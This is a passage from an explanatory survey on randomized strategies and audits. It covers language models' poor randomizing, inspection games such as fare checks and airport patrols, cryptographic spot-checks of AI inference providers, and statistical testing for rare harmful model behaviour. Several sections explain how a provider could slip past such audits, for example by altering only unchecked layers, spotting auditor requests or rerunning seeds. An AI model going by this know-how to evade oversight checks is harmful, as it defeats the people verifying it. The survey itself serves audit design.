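| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% → 99.0% | 14.7% → 9.0% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% → 52.8% | 46.9% → 30.6% | 56.2% → 13.7% |
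| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |

To estimate the gains, Foster used half the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, then tested that action on the other half. This prevents chance patterns in the first half from inflating the result. With the tool, four models were still exploitable, by about 4 to 14 percent. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but their samples were small. An opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities for every prompt might still gain as much as 18.5 percent against Luna and 14.3 percent against Haiku.

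Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2. At k = 4 and k = 8, where Row's prize was larger, it drew in only 7 percent and mostly went back to choosing an action by reasoning. Nemotron drew in 94 percent of those decisions and played close to equilibrium as Row, but as Column it still chose Left far too often because it used the tool with the wrong probabilities.

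Foster's advice follows from this. Anyone who knows the right mix should state it in the prompt and supply the random number generator, instead of relying on the model for both. If the right mix is unknown, the user has to check how often the model picks each option, and should vary the wording and the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one can still have an overall frequency of 50 percent.

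Yang and Zhang noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distributions when users explicitly asked them to run code to make the random draw. They warn that in a more complicated task, a model may fail to identify the need to randomize.

### Writing a random string first

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) get random choices from a model without any tool by prompting it to write a random string of characters and then use the string to pick an answer. Often the model adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after dividing by some number. For example, the string "q7Zk" has the codes 113, 55, 90 and 107, which add up to 365 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders of 0 to 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, this string gives tails, and heads should come up 30 percent of the time over many strings.

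The method works even if the individual characters are far from random, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose each character independently has a 70 percent chance of having an even code, and the model answers heads when the sum is even. For n characters, the probability of heads is

1/2 + (0.4^n)/2.

This is 70 percent with one character, 51.3 percent with four, and within 0.01 percentage points of 50 percent with ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general bound for independent characters. They also prove that a suitable randomly chosen hash function, which maps the whole string to one number, works even when characters depend on earlier ones, provided that no character becomes too predictable.

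This explains why the method can succeed where Jang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt failed with the same model. A single number between 0 and 1 has only a few digits, and GPT-4o produced some digits much more often than others. A long string can vary in many more places, and the arithmetic combines that variation.

Misaki and Akiba tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on five distributions. The method brought the frequencies closer to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. The exception was QwQ on a fair coin, which it already handled well without the method. When the target was 30 percent heads and 70 percent tails, GPT-4o had always answered tails, and the method removed more than 90 percent of its error by their measure. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which write long chains of reasoning, came about as close to most of the targets as a pseudorandom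 generator.

In another experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten bots designed to find patterns. The bots saw every previous move by both players, but the model saw none of them. When the prompt let the model choose freely, it lost consistently. Telling it to choose randomly helped, though the bots could still exploit it. With the string method, its average score was close to zero, which is the value of the game. Hiding the history may also have helped, since the model couldn't use its earlier moves to alternate or to even out how often it played each one.

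Small models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, often can't do the arithmetic reliably. Larger models sometimes take shortcuts, such as using only the first character of the string, and then any bias toward particular first characters carries over to the answer. The string also has to stay private until both players have moved, because an opponent who can read it can work out the next move with the same arithmetic.

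## Inspectors who must randomize: patrols and audits

Inspectors can rarely check everything, and a violator who knows which checks are coming can avoid them. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It is usually not zero-sum, because the money an inspector spends on a check doesn't go to the violator.

### Fares, fines and the cost of a check

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport as an example. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, a passenger caught without one pays 60 euros instead, and each check costs the operator 1.50 euros:

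| Operator's income, passenger's payoff | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | 1.50, −3 | 58.50, −60 |
| Operator doesn't check | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If the operator never checks, nobody needs a ticket. If it checks everyone, everyone buys a ticket and the checks bring in nothing.

Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine for riding free is 60, and each check costs the operator 1.50. If the operator checks each passenger with probability p, riding free costs 60p on average, so the incentive to cheat disappears at p = 3/60, or 5 percent. If a fraction v of passengers ride free, a check brings in 60v on average, so the operator is indifferent between checking and not checking at v = 1.50/60, or 2.5 percent. In equilibrium, the checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the cheating rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine.

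As in tennis, each side's proportions depend on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the fare gives passengers more reason to cheat, but the operator then checks 10 percent of them and the cheating rate stays at 2.5 percent. Cheaper checks lower the cheating rate without changing how often the operator checks. Doubling the fine halves both the checking rate and the cheating rate.

In this equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of checking. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus says Munich's figures roughly matched the formula for the checking rate, and suggests the checks weren't random enough. Regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time, and the inspectors didn't account enough for differences in when and how often people travel.

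### One visit in four quarters

Research on inspection games began with arms control. Avenhaus traces the first serious attempts to studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) credits the first models to Dresher in 1962 and, in 1963, to Kuhn, who had earlier solved three-card poker. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, environmental pollution and homeland security among later applications.

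Dresher's inspector has fewer visits than periods, and the other side can count the visits. Suppose an inspector can visit a company once in four quarters. The company gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector visits in the same quarter. If the inspector picks one of the four quarters with equal probability, the company can exploit this by waiting. If the visit comes in the first three quarters, the company can safely violate the rules afterward. If it doesn't, the company obeys the rules in the fourth. This earns the company 0.75 on average.

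Von Stengel's formulas give a better plan. The inspector visits with probability 1/5 in the first quarter. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third, and 1 in the fourth. Overall, the fourth quarter gets 40 percent of the visits and each of the others gets 20 percent. The company can earn only 0.6 on average, whether it violates the rules immediately or waits. These probabilities depend only on how many visits and quarters remain, so the inspector can follow the plan without knowing whether the company has already violated the rules.

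### Announcing the odds

Suppose the transport operator raises its checking rate very slightly above 5 percent, publishes the new rate and sticks to it. Buying a ticket is then the better choice for every passenger, so fare dodging stops. The operator collects 3 euros from each passenger and spends about 7.5 cents per passenger on checks, which leaves about 2.925 euros. It earned the same amount in the equilibrium with 2.5 percent cheating, so the announcement costs it practically nothing. The inspectors no longer collect fines, but they are still useful because the checks deter cheating.

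The operator here acts as a leader, committing to a strategy before the other side chooses. This helps an arms control inspector, for whom preventing a violation is better than catching one. Von Stengel shows that when such an inspector commits to the random schedule in Dresher's game, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who commits to the best mix earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium, and therefore any Nash equilibrium, of the game with simultaneous choices. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a short proof. The result requires that the other side believe the announcement and that each draw stay secret until the inspector carries it out.

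Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mix for a leader to commit to. For each action the other side could take, the leader finds the best mix among those that make this action a best response, then chooses the best of these mixes. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

For example, suppose one patrol has to protect two airport terminals:

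| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Defender's loss if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal A | 6 | 10 |
| Terminal B | 2 | 4 |

An attacker who runs into the patrol loses 2, and the defender loses nothing. If the patrol guards A with probability c, an attack on A earns 6 − 8c on average and an attack on B earns 4c − 2. The two averages are equal at c = 2/3.

The attacker chooses A only if c is at most 2/3, and the defender then loses 10(1 − c), which is at least 3.33. The attacker chooses B only if c is at least 2/3, and the defender then loses 4c, which is at least 2.67. The defender should therefore guard A just over two thirds of the time, so that the attacker chooses B. Always guarding A would lose 4, and choosing by a fair coin toss would lose 5, because the attacker would choose A.

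If both sides chose simultaneously, the patrol would also guard A two thirds of the time, but the attacker would choose A with probability 2/7 and the defender would lose 2.86 on average. Announcing the mix therefore helps the defender slightly. But if the attacker learns each day's draw, he always attacks the unguarded terminal, and the average loss rises to 6, which is worse than if the patrol guarded A every day.

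One patrol can't make both attacks unprofitable. To deter an attacker who could also stay home, it would have to be at A at least 75 percent of the time and at B at least 50 percent of the time, which adds up to 125 percent.

### Checkpoints and dog patrols in Los Angeles

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. It randomized when and where police set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which terminals they sent dog teams to.

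ARMOR, which James Pita and colleagues described in 2008, treated the police as a leader whose patrols an attacker could observe before acting. The police didn't know what kind of attacker they would face, so the model included several types, each with its own probability and payoffs. Security experts estimated the payoffs. ARMOR calculated the best mixed strategy and drew schedules from it, and officers could require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time.

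Several types of attacker make the calculation much harder. The method that solves one linear program per response must now solve one for every combination of the types' responses. With eight targets and four types of attacker, that is 4,096 programs. Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues replaced them with a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and found it much faster than listing the combinations.

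ARMOR's developers compared its schedules with uniformly random ones using the model's payoffs, and also asked the police for their opinions. ARMOR's schedules did better, but an optimal mix can't do worse than a uniform one under the payoffs used to optimize it. The comparison therefore shows how large the benefit would be if the estimated payoffs were right. It doesn't show whether real attackers would respond as the model assumes.

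Deterrence is hard to measure directly because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport without patrols would suffer one attack every 20 years on average. The chance of five years without an attack would be about 78 percent if patrols had no effect and 88 percent if they halved the risk, so five years without an attack would be little evidence that the patrols worked. Counting the weapons found at checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because better checkpoints find a larger share of the weapons people bring but may also deter people from bringing them.

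### Random checks on AI providers

Customers who pay for answers from a large language model usually can't see how the provider produced them. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the model (running it with less precise numbers). Cryptographic proofs can verify an entire computation, but they are slow to generate. In one comparison in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), such a proof took 803 seconds for an answer the model produced in about 10 seconds.

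Several recent designs therefore check only a small random part of the work. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from its records that makes later changes to them practically impossible to hide. It learns which part will be checked only after publishing the commitment, because a provider who knew in advance could do only that part properly.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and TensorCommitments checks some of them. One option is a fixed rule that always checks the layers with the most influence on the output. Baser and colleagues tested this rule against a provider who knew it and altered only the other layers, and the checks missed every alteration. They then mixed the fixed rule with a random choice among all the sets of layers that the auditor could afford to check:

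| Probability of using the fixed rule | Alterations missed | Alterations missed that changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 62.7% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| 0% | 19.8% | 10.6% |

Both percentages are shares of all attempted alterations. The fixed rule does best in the last column because the layers it ignores rarely affect the output. But a provider who tampers to save money benefits from every missed alteration, including those that leave the answer unchanged. Mixing in random choices also gives every layer some chance of being checked, provided the auditor has the resources to check any single layer.

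For a model with 13 billion parameters, TensorCommitments added 0.97 percent to the provider's running time. The auditor's work took another 0.12 percent of that time and needed no graphics processor. The system detected 96 percent of attacks in the main comparison. In separate tests of cost-cutting by the provider, it detected 99 percent of cases with skipped layers, 92 percent with simplified layers, and 90 percent with less precise numbers.

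Auditors may also be tempted to save effort. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which independent operators run a model and check each other's work. A checker already has the finished text, so it can process all the words at once instead of generating them one by one, which takes about 1 percent as much computation. But most answers are correct, so a lazy checker could approve everything without looking. The network therefore requires checkers to commit to their own results before a random draw determines which values they must reveal. A checker who hasn't done the calculation will almost certainly reveal wrong values and lose a deposit. Customer requests and checks also arrive in the same format, so operators can't tell which they are handling.

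In tests by Wang and colleagues, VeriLLM detected more than 99.8 percent of each of four kinds of cheating, including lazy checking. Reducing the sample from 1 percent to 0.2 percent of the values raised the share of missed cheating from less than 0.01 percent to 1.6 percent. Wang and colleagues report that verification takes 0.78 percent of inference time, but in their breakdown of the time per request, it takes 3.5 percent.

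*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) selects whole requests to audit instead of parts of a computation. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and the provider returns each answer with a commitment to a record of how the model chose its words. The auditor then reveals who it is and demands a proof that the record is close enough to what the advertised model would have produced. If the provider could recognize the auditor's requests, it could answer only those honestly, much as Munich's fare dodgers avoided inspectors they recognized.

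Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, but the provider has to produce one only for audited requests. Keeping the records reduced the provider's capacity by 0.3 to 1 percent. A single audit caught a dishonest request 42 to 99 percent of the time when the provider had substituted a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of the time when it had used less precise numbers.

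Guo and colleagues make up for this with about 3,000 audits a day. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. If audits catch 1 percent of those, each audit has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a flag, and a day of audits produces three flags on average. To allow for false alarms, they reject a provider only after four flags in one day. A dishonest provider would reach that number on about 35 percent of days and would have about two chances in a million of avoiding it for a month. An honest provider would reach it on fewer than one day in ten million. That last figure relies on an extrapolated false-alarm rate, because Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in their tests.

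These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of cheating. A provider who cheated on only 1 percent of requests would average 0.3 flags a day and reach four in a day less than once in five years. Counting flags over a month would detect this provider much more reliably, since it would average about nine flags and an honest provider would average at most about one.

### Proving that the sample was random

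These checks convince the person who makes the draw, but outsiders may not trust that person. Suppose a company keeps its test questions for AI models secret, so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a sample to show their quality. If the company picks the sample, it can leave out the bad questions. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a procedure called NoCherry, which lets anyone check the draw:

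1. The company computes a code for each item, signs the full list of codes, and sends it to several independent servers. The codes fix the items without revealing them.
2. Each server records when the list arrived. It rejects the list if the random number that will pick the sample is already out or due within a second.
3. A public random beacon supplies that number. This is a network of independent computers that jointly publish a new random value every three seconds, which no single member can predict or control.
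4. A fixed formula turns the beacon's value and the company's list into a sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. The company reveals the selected items, and anyone can check them against the codes. A missing item counts as a failure.

The company has to commit to its items before the beacon's value exists, so it can't choose them to suit the draw. The auditor can't influence the draw either. These protections require enough of the beacon's members, and at least one of the servers the auditor relies on, to be honest.

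If 50 of 1,000 items are bad, a 10 percent sample includes at least one of them with probability 99.6 percent. With ten bad items the probability is 65 percent, and with one it is 10 percent. A company could register the same data several times in slightly different forms and publish only the most favorable draw. Five attempts would raise its chance of hiding all ten bad items from 35 to 88 percent. NoCherry therefore has the auditor choose a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly which list they registered, so the company can't abandon a bad result.

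Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how large a sample must be to deter cheating. Suppose the company gains G from a bad item that escapes detection and loses R if the audit catches it. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating when the probability of detection is at least G/(G + R). The same condition applies to train tickets, where a fare dodger either saves 3 euros or pays 57 more than the fare, so the required probability is 3/(3 + 57), or 5 percent. For a single bad item and a 10 percent sample, the penalty R has to be at least nine times the gain G. With five hidden attempts, it would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

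The procedure shows only that the sample is a fair draw from the list the company registered. A company that removes its bad items before making the list will pass, so the auditor needs other evidence that the list is complete.

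## Auditing an AI system whose behavior varies from run to run

An auditor of an AI system whose outputs vary from run to run can ask how likely each action is, how often the system does something rare and harmful, and whether a particular output came from the declared system and random draw. Each question requires different evidence. With a thousand repeated calls, an auditor can estimate a 30 percent probability to within about three percentage points, but will usually miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 uses and can't tell whether a particular past output was drawn as declared.

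### Estimating the probabilities

The simplest way to estimate action probabilities is to send the same prompt many times, in separate conversations and with the settings the system uses in practice, and count the answers. If an action has probability p, its share of n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The share falls within two standard errors of p about 95 percent of the time. For p = 0.5, that margin is ten percentage points with 100 answers, five with 400 and one with 10,000.

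Those margins assume independent answers. Language models that can see their earlier answers tend to even them out, so the auditor should also record choices in the order the system made them. The auditor can then check for dependence with the runs test used for tennis serves, or with the correlation between each choice and the next. In 1,000 independent choices between two actions, that correlation stays within about 0.06 of zero 95 percent of the time. If successive outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, 900 calls give about the same margin as 300 independent ones.

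Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a lack of randomization, as pooling different players' choices can in O'Neill's card game. If a model always answers A to half the prompts and always answers B to the rest, the pooled frequencies are 50/50, and if the prompts arrive in random order, the answers will also look serially independent. Repeating each prompt exposes this, because the model's two answers will always match, while those of a model that tossed a fair coin would match only half the time.

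Real safety tests show a milder version of this. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) gave four models each prompt three times at temperature zero and counted harmful, incoherent or wrongly compliant replies as failures. The models failed in 14.4 percent of replies. Of the prompt-model pairs, 81.7 percent showed no failure in three tries, and the rest averaged about 2.4 failures. If every prompt had carried the same 14.4 percent risk, about 63 percent of pairs would have shown no failure, and the rest would have averaged 1.2. Allowing for the models' different failure rates raises the 63 percent only to about 65, so most of the variation was between prompts.

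### Events too rare to see in testing

If a harmful action has probability p on each use, a single test avoids it with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a system takes an action once in 10,000 uses on average, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. A million uses would produce about 100 cases.

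A clean record over m tests puts an upper limit on p. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^m = 0.05. For small p, taking natural logarithms of both sides gives −pm ≈ −3, so the limit is p ≈ 3/m, known as the rule of three.

| Tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behavior | Upper limit on the rate if no test shows it |
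|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

After 1,000 clean tests, a developer still can't rule out 3,000 cases in a million uses.

Measuring how often a behavior occurs takes many more tests than detecting it. With k observed cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so a standard error of 20 percent requires about 25 cases, or 250,000 tests if the behavior occurs once in 10,000 runs. The method used to recognize cases must also be very accurate. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a million tests will produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases.

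How the auditor divides the tests among prompts also matters. An average rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt triggers the behavior in about one run out of 10,000, or that one prompt in 10,000 triggers it every time. In the second case, a test of 1,000 different prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing the behavior, while a test of ten prompts repeated 100 times each has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it. In the first case, the two plans do equally well. New prompts drawn from ordinary use are therefore at least as good as repeats for finding out whether a behavior occurs at all. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a particular prompt triggers it always or only sometimes.

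### Repeating prompts a hundred times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), the fuller version of the repeated-prompt study, used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. All four models failed some of the time, even at temperature zero. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature zero to 3 percent at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little.

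The gap between the models depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At temperature zero, Gemma gave harmful replies 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3 percent, a ratio of about four. If failures to refuse also count, the rates are 19.5 and 1.7 percent, a ratio of eleven. Counting gibberish as well, which Gemma hardly ever produced, raises GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8 percent and lowers the ratio to 2.5.

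Checking only a few replies per prompt underestimates the number of prompts that can fail, because a prompt that fails occasionally will often pass three times in a row. The companion paper's argument that this underestimates the risk doesn't apply to the average failure rate, which even one reply per prompt estimates without bias.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by the number of uses to predict incidents, such as about 19,500 per 100,000 uses for Gemma. This prediction holds only if people's requests resemble the test prompts, which came from a list of risky topics. The uncertainty calculation also treats replies as independent, and Broadwater acknowledges that it would understate the uncertainty if replies were correlated. The problem could be severe at temperature zero, because 100 nearly identical replies provide little more information than one. The design also can't reliably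 detect very rare behavior. Even 9,000 independent tests, the number per model at temperature zero, would have a 41 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one of every 10,000 replies.

### Reaching rare behavior in stages

Some behaviors come in degrees, and an auditor can use the moderate cases to find the extreme ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with RareTrap, published in September 2026. They looked for two ways a model can waste computing power, which are writing an extremely long reply and repeating itself endlessly. For long replies, RareTrap works as follows:

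1. Draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the numerical representations of tokens inside a "surrogate" language model. Do this 1,000 times and record the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and reject any change that takes the reply below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again. The rule for making changes preserves the original probabilities among prompts above the threshold.
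4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was 6,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3 percent of the last set reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 replies, and as many independent prompts would have produced fewer than one reply that reached the target on average.

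Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights, and also Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They needed between 200 and 3,700 replies for each estimate. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3 percent of prompts. In nearly all of its longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

These probabilities describe artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and can greatly change the probabilities. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5 percent of prompts built from its own token representations, but on only 0.9 percent of those built from a small Qwen model's. The downloadable models always chose the most likely token, so their figures measure variation between prompts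 but not between repeated runs of the same prompt.

In four comparisons with plain random sampling, RareTrap's average estimates fell within the 95 percent intervals. Eshra and colleagues didn't check its accuracy for much rarer events. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually, as length does. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent tries to break into a website, has no intermediate thresholds to use.

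### Finding typical examples

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) compares methods that need only a yes-or-no label for each reply. The methods aim to build a second generator, called a sampler, that shows the rare behavior often and in the same forms and proportions as the original model. Auditors could read the sampler's output to learn what the behavior usually looks like, and could weight each reply to estimate how often the original model shows the behavior. A reply that the sampler produces 1,000 times as often as the original model counts as a thousandth of a case.

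To get correct answers for comparison, Xun and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts. They searched the replies for seven features that simple text rules can detect, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature in which the feature appeared in anywhere from about one in ten replies to one in 100,000. A sampler had to show the feature in at least 10 percent of its replies. They measured the KL divergence between its examples and the genuine ones in both directions, since one direction penalizes missing kinds of examples and the other penalizes unrealistic ones.

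No method gave accurate results with few inferences (replies generated or scored). Having a language model write system prompts that encourage the behavior took few inferences, but the results hardly improved after about 100,000. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples kept improving the results and caught up after about a million inferences. More elaborate training methods from earlier research almost never did better with the same number of inferences. However, an auditor must find genuine examples before fine-tuning, and each takes 100,000 replies on average when the behavior occurs in one reply in 100,000.

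When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model used a particular swear word in about one reply in 18,000. In one of those replies, it explained the phrase and used the word in a comparison. A sampler built with a system prompt swore at the user instead. Someone who read only the sampler's replies would misunderstand how the original model fails.

The benchmark covers only single short replies to fixed prompts, and few real harms are as easy to recognize as a swear word. In a few tests on 27- and 31-billion-parameter models, the low-compute methods were still inaccurate. Every method did worse on two behaviors that required longer replies and a language model to judge them, though part of that difference arises because KL divergence adds up over the length of a reply.

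### Why identical settings give different outputs

Repeated calls at temperature zero often give different text, even though they should give identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the order in which computers add numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

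*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical calls to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. Thinking Machines found that such variation comes mainly from changes in how many users' requests a server handles together, although many people blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The number of requests affects how the server divides up the sums, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and all the later text then follows from a different word.

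Engineers can reduce this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that this left only one distinct output but increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42. Different hardware or software can still give different results.

This accidental variation is no substitute for a mixed strategy. It matters only when tokens are nearly tied, and nobody chooses its probabilities.

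### Replaying an output from its seed

Exact replay is therefore too strict a test for most services, but an auditor can allow for small numerical differences. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to do this. It relies on a common sampling method that adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by the temperature, so each token is chosen with its usual softmax probability. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the random numbers.

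Suppose the logits are 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Adding each random number to its logit gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so the system outputs B. An auditor's trusted copy, running on other hardware, might calculate logits of 2.01 and 1.49. Its totals would be 2.11 and 2.39, so it would also choose B. If the provider had reported A, the auditor would record a gap of 0.28 between the two totals. Without the seed, A would have looked normal, because it is the more likely token.

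The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's whole reply into the trusted copy in a single pass and calculates the gap at every token. Each comparison uses the provider's preceding text, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the later ones. The auditor then compares the average gap with the averages from honest runs, in which more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It detected 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights with much less precision, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, when honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, the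 standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

Much of this evidence comes from combining many tokens, and a single decision may prove little. If a system chooses between two actions with equal probability, an output drawn with the wrong seed will still match the replay half the time. Ten such decisions would all match in only about one of 1,000 replays.

The auditor needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies by letting a smaller model propose tokens. At temperature zero the auditor doesn't need the seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the proper model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others.

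Without the weights or a seed, an auditor can only compare how often different outputs occur. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that uses language models' inability to randomize well. The auditor repeatedly requests random numbers or short random strings from a service and compares the biases in its answers with those of known models. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute model. Suppose the genuine model gives an unusual answer 2 percent of the time and the substitute does so 60 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the service's answers are unusual, the substitute handles about (20 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 31 percent, of the requests.

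When a substitute model handled 30 percent of requests, IRIS detected it 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases. These rates cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their numerical precision and software differed, so a flag doesn't prove fraud. Since the evidence comes from many separate requests, it can't show which model wrote a particular reply.

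### Keeping the draw secret and checkable

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why a random decision is hard to challenge afterward. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, because tails sometimes comes up. Publishing the program doesn't solve this. Computerized lotteries often take their randomness from things like the time of day and mouse movements, according to an article on an LSE (London School of Economics) blog, so a reviewer can confirm that the program draws a random number but not that the right person won.

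The solution is to fix the source of the draw in advance without revealing it. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a way to do this for the US agency that searches air travelers. Each morning the agency would pick a secret number, R, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. Officials would then roll dice in public to get a second number, S, and add the two to make the day's key. A fixed formula applied to the key and each traveler's name would determine whether that person is searched. At the end of the day, the agency would reveal R so that anyone could check the decisions.

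Travelers can't predict the result because they don't know R, and the agency can't pick a convenient key because it commits to R before the dice determine S. The agency needs a new R every day because revealing a reused R would let travelers predict future searches.

An AI system could get its seeds the same way, calculating a separate one for each decision from the key and a decision number. The operator would also have to log the input, the model version and the settings. For a program like Ataraxos, which samples possible positions before each move in Stratego, the operator should also log the seeds for that search. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can rewrite logs, so the operator should commit to the entries as they are made or send them to a system that the operator can't alter.

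The operator must also be unable to choose the draw. Otherwise, the operator could run the system with many seeds and present only the most convenient run, the same trick as registering a data set several times to get a favorable audit sample. Replaying the chosen run wouldn't reveal this, since every run would replay perfectly. Fixed decision numbers prevent the trick, provided the operator can't discard a number and use the next one.

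A successful replay shows that an output followed from the declared system, input and seed. It doesn't explain why the system gave that action the probability it did, or show that the probability was acceptable. If a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose that had a one-in-10,000 chance, replay can confirm that the random draw was made correctly, but the fault is that the system allowed that chance at all. Kroll and colleagues make the same distinction for rules in general, noting that proof that an authority applied its announced rule consistently doesn't show that the rule is good. An auditor can estimate the probabilities by running the same input with many other seeds, but rare events again require large samples.

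### Whether to require deterministic behavior

A regulator could instead require that a system always give the same output for the same input. Developers could reproduce every failure, and one test would show what the system does with a given input. People with identical cases would also receive identical decisions. If a harmful action has a 1 percent probability at some prompt, a system that always takes the most likely action will never take the harmful one at that prompt.

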